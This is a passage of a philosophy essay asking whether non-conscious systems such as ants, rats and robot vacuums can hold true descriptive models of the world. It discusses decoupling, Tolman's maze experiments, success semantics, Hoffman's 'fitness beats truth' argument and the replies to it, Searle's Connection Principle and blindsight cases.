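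Groups of robots can also do things that none of them represents. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) recalls the roboticist Maja Mataric showing a videotape of her robots moving through a laboratory together. She remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." Dennett admired this work, but he thought the "intelligence without representation" school underrated how much more a system can sometimes do when it explicitly represents its own activities.

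Carruthers considers whether bees might be built like Brooks' robots, with a separate system for each kind of behaviour. He thinks they would need at least five such systems, including ones for scouting, returning to the hive and following dances. Each would have to repeat much the same calculations of distance and direction, which would be wasteful because brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

An animal that travels between ten places and stores a separate direction for every trip needs $10 \times 9 = 90$ directions. An animal that stores the ten positions instead can work out any direction by subtracting one position from another. If one of the places moves, the first animal has to correct 18 directions and the second has to correct one position. But an animal that only travels between two places has to store two items either way, so a map saves it nothing. Brooks' approach may therefore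 be right only for creatures with few aims.

### Whether basic minds have content

In books published in 2013 and 2017, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Brooks. They hold that basic minds, including those of animals and infants, respond to the world and act with purpose without representing anything as being a certain way. They think only minds that have acquired language and its social practices have contents that can be true or false. One of their main reasons is that a mere correlation, like the one between dark clouds and rain, is never true or false.

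Sachs replies that they treat all representation as language-like. If having content means making claims that one could state and defend in a language, a rat has none. But neuroscientists also explain behaviour by map-like states that match the surroundings more or less well, and Sachs argues that an animal can lack the first kind of content and still have the second. He thinks his view better explains how children learn to talk, since an infant could begin with map-like representations of the people around it. Hutto and Glenda Satne have proposed instead that infants have a primitive directedness towards things, without content, which they call "Ur-intentionality".

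Sachs' reply leaves Hutto and Myin room to say that a map in the brain is only more or less *useful*, but this does not explain the pattern of an animal's failures. Suppose the rabbit's map puts the burrow five metres too far west. The rabbit will miss the burrow by five metres to the west whether it is fleeing from a fox, going home to sleep or trying to get out of the rain, but it will have no trouble finding the berries. One mistake about where the burrow is can explain all these failures. If the rabbit had a separate instruction for each aim, there would be no reason for the instructions to go wrong together.

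### One stored state and many aims

This suggests that a stored state describes to the extent that it can serve many aims, including new ones. Philosophers call this property decoupling, although they use the word in several senses. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports that Kim Sterelny used "decoupled representation" for inner states that track the world but do not have the function of controlling particular behaviours. Ward herself applies decoupling to directive states. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, so the intention has one aim and many possible means, whereas a description can serve many aims.

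Fixed reflexes are at the other extreme. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but Ward denies that it represents a command to contract. The Australian digger wasp's behavior is more impressive but not much more flexible. She builds an elaborate tower over the burrow where she lays her eggs, and perception guides each stage. But Carruthers reports that she can't make even minor repairs, or adjust when an experimenter buries the tower in sand and makes it useless. She perceives the surfaces she is building on, but in this context she seems able to use that information only for the next stage of building.

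A robot vacuum is a better example. It uses the same floor plan to clean the living room, return to its charger and keep out of the nursery. If someone spills rice by the sofa, they can send the vacuum straight there, even though it has never been sent there before. The floor plan is also more clearly non-conscious than anything in a bee. So by this criterion, a model can describe the world without anyone being aware of the model. The same test applies to AI models trained only for reward.

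The robot's battery serves every aim the robot has, but it doesn't count as a description of the room, because its charge doesn't match the room's layout and can't be wrong about it. Decoupling only helps to decide whether a state that meets those two requirements describes or directs. The state doesn't have to actually serve many aims, as long as it could. Someone who looks up a train time, catches the train and never thinks of it again still had a description, because they could have used it to meet a friend at the station.

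### Tolman's rats

New aims are the hardest test, because neither evolution nor training could have supplied an instruction for them. The American psychologist Edward Tolman devised such tests for rats. Koons and Sachs trace Sellars' idea of picturing partly to Tolman's work, since Sellars mentioned Tolman's cognitive maps in 1949, eleven years before he described the robot.

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions once a day. One group always found food at the end, and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days, then food from the eleventh day on. Before that, these rats went into many more dead ends than the rats that were getting food. Within about a day of their first meal, they did at least as well. 1cademy's *Tolman's Latent Learning Experiment* gives the usual interpretation, that they had formed a cognitive map while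 exploring without a reward.

The rats had evidently stored something about the maze before they had much reason to use it, an ability Millikan regards as advanced. But what they stored needn't have been a map. Perhaps being taken out of the maze was enough of a reward for them to form a weak habit of making the right turns, and the food gave them a reason to hurry. To rule this out, an experimenter has to block the habitual route.

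*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* describes a 1946 experiment in which Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 female rats to cross a round platform and follow a long raised path with several right-angled turns to a reward. By the day of the test, each rat had completed the route five times. The experimenters then blocked the path and offered a choice of new ones. According to *Rodent maze studies*, the maze now had twenty arms, which spread out from the platform like sunbeams, and only one pointed towards the food. Tolman reported that about 36 per cent of the rats chose that arm, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance.

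This result may not show that the rats had a map, because the only light in the room was a lamp just behind the reward, and a rat that simply went towards the light would have chosen the same arm. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis (a statistical review of many experiments), also found poor replicability and little evidence that rats take shortcuts. One of its authors, posting online as elduvelle (2026), wrote that the most solid replications found completely different results, while those with somewhat similar results were too small or poorly designed.

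*Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* reports that people in a virtual version of the maze also did not take the kind of shortcut that Tolman had described in rats. People do have descriptive knowledge of places, so a rat's failure to take a shortcut is weak evidence that the rat has none. A rat might know which junction leads to which, and use this to find food one day and water the next, without knowing distances and angles well enough to cut across. Tolman's detour experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that rats have accurate maps, but the failure to replicate it doesn't show that rats know only a set of instructions.

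### How much decoupling is enough

Decoupling is a matter of degree, and a state's degree of decoupling depends on how we count aims. Ward faces a similar problem with behaviours. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, then even a heart has several ways of moving blood around the body. She suggests that the right count may depend on what investigators are trying to explain, or on which differences matter to the part of the system that uses the state. For aims, a reasonable rule is to count two as different if the animal can have one without the other and would act differently because of it. By this rule, the rabbit's hunger and fear are two aims, but wanting the berries on the left of the bush and wanting those on the right are probably the same aim.

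Ward reports that some philosophers of signalling treat the difference between describing and directing as gradual. On their view, a signal is more of a command the more tightly it is tied to one response, and more of a statement if the receiver acts on it differently in different situations. By this standard, the hen's call is nearly all command, while the ant's record is a pushmi-pullyu with a modest descriptive side. The record can guide the ant home after any number of different walks, but the sceptic is partly right about it, because in the experiments it served only that one aim.

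If description comes in degrees, there may be no exact point at which a practical model begins to describe. That is a problem for the argument against non-conscious pictures, which requires every non-conscious model to fail at least one requirement. Anyone who wants them to fail this requirement has to say how much decoupling is enough, and justify that threshold by something other than a wish to exclude things that aren't conscious. It will be hard to find a threshold that separates conscious things from non-conscious ones. A cheap robot vacuum uses its floor plan in more ways than the ant in the channel used its record, but few people would think the vacuum is more likely to be conscious.

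## Whether practical success shows that a model is true

A robot vacuum's success in using one floor plan for many different jobs can suggest that the plan is accurate, but success doesn't always come from accuracy. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Similarly, the errors of the desert ants that wore stilts on both journeys cancelled out. A genuine picture has to succeed because it is true, so we need to know how closely truth and success are connected.

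Some philosophers think that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which acting on it succeeds. Some psychologists think that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, so the success of a creature's perceptions is not evidence that they are true.

### Ramsey's chicken

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it. This behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we might therefore call the behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, and that the belief is true if they are (quoted in Nanay, 2012, *Success semantics*). He limited this account to simple cases and excluded beliefs that people consciously assert in words.

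In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. Under his theory, called success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them. Suppose Ana believes that there are cookies in the cupboard. If she is hungry, she will open the cupboard and take one, and if she wants to keep them from her brother, she will move them. Both actions succeed only if there are cookies in the cupboard, so that is her belief's truth condition. This account doesn't require awareness, so an entry on the tape of Sellars' robot could get its truth condition in the same way.

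Ana's success also depends on her other beliefs. If she thinks the cupboard is in the cellar when it is in the kitchen, she won't get the cookies. Defenders of the theory answer by comparing many actions, as in solving simultaneous equations. Ana's belief about the cookies combines with different beliefs on different occasions, and its truth condition is what it contributes each time.

Robert Brandom raised a harder problem in 1994. Ana's beliefs may all be true, and she may still fail because the cupboard is locked. If she has never thought about the lock, no false belief explains her failure, so the truth of her beliefs did not guarantee success.

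Whyte replied that Ana also believes that nothing will get in her way, and that this belief is false. Nanay thinks the reply fails however we understand the extra belief. If it is a belief that people need before they will act, the problem is that people often try things they think may fail, and not expecting an obstacle is different from believing that there isn't one. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory becomes true by definition and uninformative.

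González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality is too hasty, because we could still learn what a belief means by comparing different actions, but he doubts that such comparisons can ever isolate a single belief. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If they cook pasta in it, they will fail if the pasta is rotten, though this wouldn't stop them from using the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. The calibration will fail if the water is very salty, which doesn't spoil the pasta. Comparing the two actions shows that the belief is not about rotten pasta or salt. But very low air pressure spoils both actions, because it makes the water boil at a much lower temperature. A third action might rule out air pressure, but there may always be another obstacle that affects everything the person would do with the belief. González de Prado Salas thinks this is a particular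 problem for animals and young children, who can act on a given representation in only a few ways.

Nanay's solution is to apply the theory only to the states that directly guide an action, and to require only that their being correct makes success more likely. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight. Getting these properties right doesn't guarantee success, since the apple might explode, but it improves the person's chances whatever else they believe.

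He illustrates such states with goggles that shift everything a person sees to the left. Someone wearing them who throws a basketball at a basket misses to the left at first, but learns to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Nanay argues that during this readjustment their beliefs about where the basket is and their experience of it stay the same, so something else must be guiding the throw. If he is right, a state that is neither a belief nor an experience can be wrong about where the basket is, and that error can spoil the throw. González de Prado Salas thinks that unforeseen obstacles defeat this version too.

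Brandom's objection seems to me to be fatal to the idea that truth guarantees success, but a genuine picture doesn't need a guarantee.

Ana's belief that her cookies are in the cupboard can be true even if the cupboard is locked and she can't get them. When she does get them, she succeeds partly because they were where she thought they were.

This explanation would be circular if being true just meant leading to success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* reports that Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this difficulty for theories like Ramsey's and Millikan's, and defends those theories against it. One answer is that past successes determine only what an ant's record represents. Whether the record is accurate depends on where the nest is now, so accuracy can explain why this ant got home.

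We can explain the ant's return without the word "true" by saying that its record stood for ten metres and the nest was ten metres away. *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn, 2021) describes this as the standard reply of philosophers who think that truth is not a substantial property. Critics answer that such paraphrases lose the general point that accurate records tend to bring ants home. On either view, a model's truth explains its success if the model succeeds because things are as it represents them. The person with the fast watch does not succeed for this reason, and would discover the error as soon as they arranged to meet a friend at the station.

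### Perception as a desktop

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks perception fails the test in almost every case. Like Dennett with his user-illusion, he compares what we perceive to the icons on a computer's desktop. Mark et al. (2010), which Hoffman co-wrote, argues that perceptions could save an animal time and energy by hiding the world's complexity, as icons hide the computer's.

A simple example shows how hiding the truth could benefit a creature that needs water but can drown in it. The water level at each site is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and these levels are worth 0, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 0 points respectively. The creature can inspect two sites before choosing one, but it has only two signals.

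A "low–high" creature has one signal for levels 1 to 3 and another for levels 4 to 6. Low sites and high sites are both worth 5 points on average, so its signals don't help it to choose, and it earns 5. A "good–bad" creature has one signal for levels 3 and 4 and another for the rest. Good sites are worth 10 points, and bad ones are worth 2.5 on average. The chance that at least one of the two sites is good is $1 - (2/3)^2 = 5/9$, so the creature earns an average of

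$$\tfrac{5}{9} \times 10 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 2.5 \approx 6.67.$$

Good–bad creatures will therefore leave more descendants. Hoffman calls perceptions like the low–high creature's veridical, because the order of the signals matches the order of the water levels. The good–bad creature's signals do not match that order, since a bad site may have either more or less water than a good one. In *The interface theory of perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash concluded that veridical perception survives only "if fitness varies monotonically with truth", which here would mean that more water was always better or always worse. They think this is unusual, because living things often need moderate amounts of things such as salt or oxygen.

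But the good–bad creature isn't deceived. Its "good" signal is right when the level is 3 or 4, and wrong if a fault triggers it at level 6. Whether a site is good for the creature is a matter of fact, just like whether a mouse fits under a shed. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez therefore takes Hoffman's argument to apply only to truths that don't depend on the creature.

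The same goes for one of Hoffman's favourite examples, an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. Hoffman thinks this shows that the beetle relies on a trick that used to work rather than on the truth. Jonathan Cohen replied that the beetle may correctly represent a shiny brown surface. These cases show that we can't infer from a creature's success which features of the world its signals represent, but they don't show that the signals are false.

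### What the theorem assumes

Hoffman and his colleagues also have a more general argument. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) models a creature whose senses turn each state of the world into one of $n$ sensory states. Each state of the world has a prior probability and a payoff. The creature knows these probabilities and payoffs, and how its senses work. It observes several sites and chooses one.

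The theorem compares two strategies for choosing a site. A creature using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensory state, then picks the site whose most probable state has the highest payoff. A creature using the "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each sensory state across all its possible causes, then picks the site with the highest average.

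In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points. One smell most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3, so the Truth creature follows the first smell and earns 5 points on average. But the second smell has a one in five chance of coming from the food worth 20. The Fitness-only creature takes this into account, follows the second smell and earns 6.6 points on average.

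According to the theorem, if we consider all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}.$$

Strict dominance means that Fitness-only would eventually drive Truth to extinction in a very large population. The lower bound on the probability of strict dominance is 7/9 for ten sensory states and approaches 1 as the number of states grows, but it guarantees nothing for two or three states.

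Most of the proof is straightforward, because Fitness-only picks the site with the highest average payoff by definition, so Truth can never make a better first choice. The rest estimates how often both strategies prefer the same site. The 2017 version of the proof divides the $n$ ways of agreeing by the number of pairs of *different* sites, $n(n-1)/2$, and gets a probability of $2/(n-1)$. For two sensory states this is a probability of 2, so the count must be wrong. The exact bound is therefore doubtful, but no strategy can beat the highest average payoff by ignoring some of the possibilities.

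Both creatures have the same senses, so the one that loses doesn't have truer perceptions than the one that wins. It loses because it treats its best guess as certain. A person who thinks a mushroom is probably edible doesn't have to eat it, and a creature that cared about the truth could likewise keep track of all the probabilities and weigh the payoffs by them. It would then choose exactly as the Fitness-only creature does. The Fitness-only strategy, as the theorem describes it, itself depends on accurate probabilities for states of the world, although natural selection could build in the right preferences without the creature calculating anything.

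Prakash and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that what we perceive may have no structural correspondence to the world. The theorem can't support this, because it holds the creature's senses fixed and so doesn't show which senses evolution would favour. The water example does compare creatures with different senses, but those creatures have only one aim.

### When the aim changes

Suppose the creatures now want as much water as possible, perhaps to keep their eggs wet, and each site is worth as many points as its level. Low sites are worth 2 points on average and high sites 5, and the chance that at least one of two sites is high is 3/4. The low–high creature earns $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 4.25$ points on average. Good and bad sites are both worth 3.5 on average, so the good–bad creature's signals are now useless and it averages only 3.5.

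One extra aim does not necessarily favour the low–high creature, which gains 0.75 points under the new aim but loses 1.67 under the old one. If a point is worth the same under both, the creature does better overall only if it pursues the new aim at least about 70 per cent of the time. But the low–high signals would also help with other aims, such as finding as little water as possible, for which the good–bad signals are useless too.

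Martínez built a model of this kind, based on bark beetles that choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. He first reproduced Hoffman's result, using a creature that chooses among three resources. It perceives a quantity between 0 and 1 through four signals, where the best quantity is in the middle. The highest payoff with signals that preserve the order of the quantities is 0.48. The highest payoff overall is 0.67, with signals that don't preserve the order.

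He then made the best quantity low on dark trees and high on light ones, and let the creature learn the colour of the bark through another sense. With signals that tracked usefulness across both settings, the creature earned only 0.44, because those signals grouped the best quantity for dark trees with the best for light trees. With signals that preserved the order of the quantities, it earned 0.66, because it could look for a low quantity on dark bark and a high one on light bark. Usefulness-tracking signals did better only when the best quantities for the two kinds of tree were close together.

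Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for creatures that respond to a single cue in a fixed way. A creature that has to combine a signal with other information before it knows what is useful does better if the signal tracks the quantity itself and the creature decides later what to do. This helps explain why, in the previous section, the states that could serve many aims were also the ones that described the world.

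In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh saw "no principled reason why" having more aims should make perception more truthful, but they left the question open until someone had built detailed models. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues tested it with evolutionary simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). Their simulated creatures saw each of eleven quantities of a resource as either red or green. Each generation had 1,000 creatures, which made 100 choices each and had offspring in proportion to what they earned. Occasional mutations changed the colour a creature saw for one of the quantities. The experimenters counted a creature's perception as veridical if every quantity it saw in one colour was larger than every quantity it saw in the other.

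They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each for every number of tasks. Veridical perception was the most common kind at the end of 8 per cent of the simulations with one task, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, most of the creatures divided the quantities as evenly as possible, into five and six.

These results depend on perception staying the same when the creature's goal changes. Otherwise, a creature could use good–bad signals when it was thirsty and low–high signals when it was looking after its eggs. Berke and colleagues find some support for their assumption in visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. But the authors acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how much goals affect perception, and they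 present their conclusion as conditional on the assumption.

Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also holds when payoffs change, because both strategies always have access to the current payoffs. But then the creature's senses stay the same while its choices change, and that arrangement favoured veridical perception in the simulations.

The simulations also used smooth payoff curves, so similar quantities usually had similar payoffs. If the payoffs had been scattered at random, seeing neighbouring quantities in the same colour would have had no advantage. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has argued that we have no good reason to assume that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world. She seems right about many of the things animals need. For example, two pools with nearly the same amount of salt will usually have nearly the same effect on a frog's eggs.

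In a more recent paper, Dalla Riva gives a mathematical explanation of why extra tasks matter. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, measures how far a set of tasks distinguishes two states of the world by the average squared difference between their payoffs. In the water example, levels 2 and 5 are both worth 5 points to a thirsty creature, so the difference is zero and the creature loses nothing by having one signal for both. If it wants as much water as possible half of the time, the difference becomes

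$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5-5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-5)^2 = 4.5.$$

Dalla Riva proves that a creature with fixed senses can judge payoffs without loss if and only if it never uses one signal for states whose payoffs differ in at least one of its tasks. The thirsty creature needs only three signals, one for each payoff, but a creature with both aims needs six. If it has fewer signals than it needs, it does best to merge the states whose confusion causes the least loss. Hoffman's interface is the special case with only one task.

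Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality", but it is less than we usually mean by an accurate picture. A creature could have six signals for the six water levels in any order, like a thermometer with its numbers shuffled, and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem shows that useful perception preserves distinctions, but not that it preserves relations such as having more water. Anderson's 2015 objection to Hoffman, which Dalla Riva quotes, helps to explain why a creature might need to perceive those relations too. Animals have to correct imbalances during their lives, and a creature whose signal means only "bad" can't tell whether to look for a wetter place or a drier one. Angelucci similarly concludes, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, that changes in the environment favour creatures whose perceptions are at least partly accurate.

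### Whether the interface argument undermines itself

Hoffman's conclusion goes well beyond the claim that creatures sort things by their usefulness. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he wrote that space, time, physical objects and causality are "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". But biologists learned about evolution by observing fossils, animals and their offspring, which are all physical objects in space and time. If observation gives no insight into such things, it is hard to see why we should believe in evolution, which is where Hoffman's argument starts. The Psychonomic Society's commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* says that the theory ends in solipsism and contradicts itself.

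Hoffman can reply that he accepts the usual account of evolution only for the sake of argument. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), the published version of the theorem, starts its abstract from the assumption that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. If this assumption and the theory of evolution together imply that perceptions are not true, anyone who accepts both has a problem. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it doesn't show which assumption to give up. It also could not show that perception really is an interface that natural selection has shaped, because that claim requires natural selection to be real.

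He could also say that he needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory, which is that things that copy themselves more successfully become more common. This would avoid any commitment to fossils or animals. But "more common" means more common than before, and selection is hard to understand without time.

The more modest claim doesn't undermine itself. A biologist can measure the water at each site and find that the good–bad creature treats levels 2 and 5 alike. The biologist needs a better picture of the water than the creature has, but not a perfect one. We can check whether a model's success is due to its accuracy only in cases like this, where we have a better picture to compare it with.

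### Whether even science needs to be true

The biologist's own picture might be no more than useful. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. On his view, scientists can accept a theory about electrons, use it and test it without believing that electrons exist.

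Many philosophers argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered with a comparison to evolution. Mice that didn't run from cats died out, so we can explain why mice run without supposing that they correctly perceive cats as enemies. Similarly, scientists discard theories that fail, so we shouldn't be surprised that the remaining ones succeed.

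This explains why the theories we have are successful, but not what makes any particular theory succeed. Similarly, natural selection explains why living ants are good at getting home, but to explain why a particular ant on stilts missed its nest, we have to compare the distance it recorded with the actual distance.

Van Fraassen's view also challenges practical models less than it challenges theoretical physics. He doubted that we need to believe theories' claims about unobservable things, but he accepted that there are truths about observable ones. People can see both the sofa marked on a robot's floor plan and the nest an ant returns to, so a floor plan could be true by his standards even if we should remain undecided about electrons.

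Van Fraassen would object more to the phrase "picture of the world". According to Szubka, van Fraassen held in 1999 that "clear thinking in local matters does not require" a world view or any other global scheme, even a potential one. This point may also apply to robots and ants. A robot vacuum's plan of one floor, or an ant's record of the way back to its nest, can be accurate without being part of a picture of everything.

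## Whether a picture needs a conscious subject

A desert ant's record of its distance from the nest matches something in the world, can be wrong about it, and helps to explain why the ant gets home. Someone could accept all this and still deny that the record is a picture, on the grounds that a picture has to show something to somebody. In The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel denied for a similar reason that Dennett's manifest image is an image. On this view, a genuine picture needs a phenomenally conscious subject.

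The claim that a picture needs a conscious subject has a strict version and a loose one. On the strict version, the picture itself must be conscious, or at least able to become conscious. On the loose version, it need only belong to a creature that is sometimes conscious of something. The inner states that adjust a pedestrian's steps to a sloping pavement may fail the strict version but meet the loose one, because the pedestrian is conscious of other things. A robot vacuum's floor plan meets neither, assuming robot vacuums are never conscious.

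### Original and derived content

A paper map of Lisbon represents streets because people drew it, decided what its lines would mean and know how to read it. Philosophers call its content derived because it depends on the content of something else, in this case people's thoughts. Content that doesn't depend on the content of anything else is called original. The philosopher John Searle thought words have only derived content. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, he traced their meaning to the mind's intrinsic intentionality, where "intentionality" means aboutness and "intrinsic" means what others call original.

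A robot's floor plan differs from a paper map, even though engineers decided how the robot would store walls and furniture. The engineers have never seen the owner's living room, so the robot's sensors have to put the sofa on the plan. The robot then steers by the plan, even if the owner never opens the app that displays it. Unlike the maps that Sellars called parasitical, the plan doesn't need a reader. Searle thought that this independence was not enough for original content.

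### Searle's Connection Principle

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued that every unconscious state with intrinsic content must be accessible to consciousness in principle. He called this the Connection Principle. He argued for it in six steps, which come down to these:

1. Every state with original content presents things under some aspect.
2. No facts about behaviour, neurons or causes in the surroundings settle which aspect it is.
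3. Consciousness does settle it.
4. So an unconscious state can have original content only if it is potentially conscious.

Someone can think of Venus under one aspect, as the morning star, without realizing that it is also the evening star. The premise about behaviour and causes is plausible for simple machines such as Sellars' robot, whose mark might stand for the sofa or only for its front. But a person who thinks about a sofa seems to know whether they mean the sofa or only its front.

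Searle's view allows people to have many unconscious beliefs. Someone who isn't thinking about Paris still believes that it is in France, because they would consciously think so if asked. But linguists and psychologists also attribute to people rules of grammar and stages of visual processing that nobody can bring to mind. Searle concluded that these are not representations, and that there are only neural mechanisms producing patterns of behaviour useful to the organism. By the same reasoning, a machine that could never be conscious has no original picture of anything.

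Critics have disputed the claim that only consciousness can settle an aspect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Robert Van Gulick argued that Searle's notion of an aspect already assumes consciousness, and that something else could settle an aspect on a more neutral notion. The obvious candidate is a state's functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Suppose a robot's laser scanner records a sofa as an obstacle in the corner, while its camera records the same sofa as something covered in fabric, and nothing in the robot connects the two entries. If someone pushes the sofa across the room while the camera is off, the robot updates the obstacle entry and steers around the sofa. But if its owner sends it to clean beside the fabric, it drives to the old corner. The robot represents the sofa under two aspects, much as the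 stargazer does Venus, and an engineer can tell the entries apart without appealing to conscious experience.

Functional roles may still be too coarse to determine whether a state represents the sofa or only its front. Some philosophers argue for this with an example from Saul Kripke. "Quus" gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has done nothing that distinguishes the two operations, but they seem to mean plus. If no physical fact explains why they mean plus, perhaps consciousness does.

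This argument has two drawbacks. If the physical facts leave content open and consciousness settles it, then consciousness must be something over and above the physical facts. Meaning plus must also feel different from meaning quus, and many philosophers doubt that thoughts have such distinctive feelings. Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was president. The first time, he had images and sounds from a speech on CNN. The second time, after doodling and wandering around the room, he noticed nothing "distinctly Bush-like".

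Even if the argument succeeds for arithmetic, a robot's mark for a sofa is still wrong if there is no sofa in the room, whether the mark stands for the whole sofa or only its front.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle never explains why content should need consciousness. They think he picks consciousness because he can't think of anything else that would separate original content from the fake kind, and that he gives no reason to pick it over relative humidity. They also doubt that every unconscious state could have been conscious. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, their guesses about its first letter and number of syllables are much better than chance. One standard explanation is that an inner representation of the word is active, but too weakly to reach consciousness. If it became conscious, its effects would be so different that it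 might no longer count as the same state. In that case, the person has a state that is about a word and could not have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. The missing explanation seems to be the more serious problem, and later philosophers have tried to supply it.

### Putting consciousness first

Phenomenal intentionality is aboutness that comes from what an experience is like. Terence Horgan and John Tienson describe seeing a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen appears to be at a certain place in a room. They think anyone who had exactly this experience would thereby represent a pen in a room, whatever caused it. Charles Siewert similarly argued that if it looks to someone as if there is an X in front of them, that is enough to make them accurate or inaccurate, depending on whether an X is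 there.

If they are right, consciousness is sufficient for a picture, but the argument against non-conscious pictures needs it to be necessary, which these examples can't show. The claim that all other content depends on conscious content therefore needs separate support, and its defenders usually argue for it by pointing to the failings of rival theories. Woodward, for instance, argues that causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another. It does seem mysterious how a state could come to mean anything to a creature just by varying with something outside it. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea would agree that this is not enough, which is why their theories also appeal to functions, use and the explanation of success.

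Philosophers who think representation depends on consciousness disagree about whether and how unconscious states represent anything. Horgan and Tienson hold that some of these states have content because of their connections to conscious ones. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, would ascribe to it. Angela Mendelovici denies that unconscious states truly represent anything, though she accepts that treating them as if they did can be useful.

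Kriegel's view does not require a picture's owner to be conscious, so it leaves more room for robots than it first appears to. The ideal interpreter doesn't have to exist, and would presumably ascribe "there is a sofa by the door" to a floor plan as readily as to someone's brain state. The plan would then have derived content, and the only consciousness involved would be that of a merely possible interpreter.

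Mendelovici's view is more hostile, but it is compatible with most of the facts about the robot. She emphasizes that all sides agree that unconscious states have functional roles and track things in the surroundings. So she can accept that an engineer explains a robot's collisions by comparing its plan with the room, but she denies that the plan *really* represents the room. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, his 1990 reply to Searle, doubted that many cognitive scientists cared whether the deeply unconscious states in their theories counted as mental. Someone who wants to know whether a floor plan is a true account of a room might be just as indifferent. If the plan can match the room, fail to match it and explain what the robot does, then denying that it represents the room needs to rule out more than the use of the word "represents".

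Tye reverses the order of explanation: states first represent the world, then become conscious experiences when they play a certain role in a global workspace, a system that makes information available across the brain. On his view, there could easily be representations that never become conscious. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023), a comment on work by Mendelovici and David Bourget, dismisses consciousness-first theories as general accounts of intentionality because so much of it is unconscious. This objection would be decisive if everyone agreed on an example of unconscious intentionality. The best-known candidates come from people with brain damage.

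### Seeing without knowing it

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the main area at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes, can respond to things they say they can't see. This ability is called blindsight. An early case was a monkey called Helen. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalls meeting her a year after his supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, had removed this area from her brain. She seemed completely blind. Humphrey reasoned that frogs see with an older pathway to the midbrain, which was still intact in Helen, and began offering her treats for reaching towards things. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

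Helen couldn't say whether she was conscious of the peanuts, but human patients can say what they are conscious of. The most studied is GY, who lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight. The injury left him with almost no sight to the right. Yet when experimenters make him guess which way something is moving on his blind side, he can be right almost every time.

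At the age of 52, the patient TN lost the visual cortex on both sides to two strokes 36 days apart. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which he could not report any of the small white circles flashed at 64 positions in front of him. But in 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a corridor without help and avoided the obstacles in it. *Unconscious knowledge* gives this case special weight because nobody was asking him to guess. The evidence comes from only one man, however, and according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, TN uses a stick in everyday life and needs someone to guide him.

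Carbon monoxide poisoning left the patient DF able to see colours and textures but unable to recognize shapes. In a study published in 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot. She could not reliably describe its slant or hold up a card at the same angle, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand approached. She also opened her fingers wider to pick up wider blocks, although she could not use her fingers to show how wide the blocks were.

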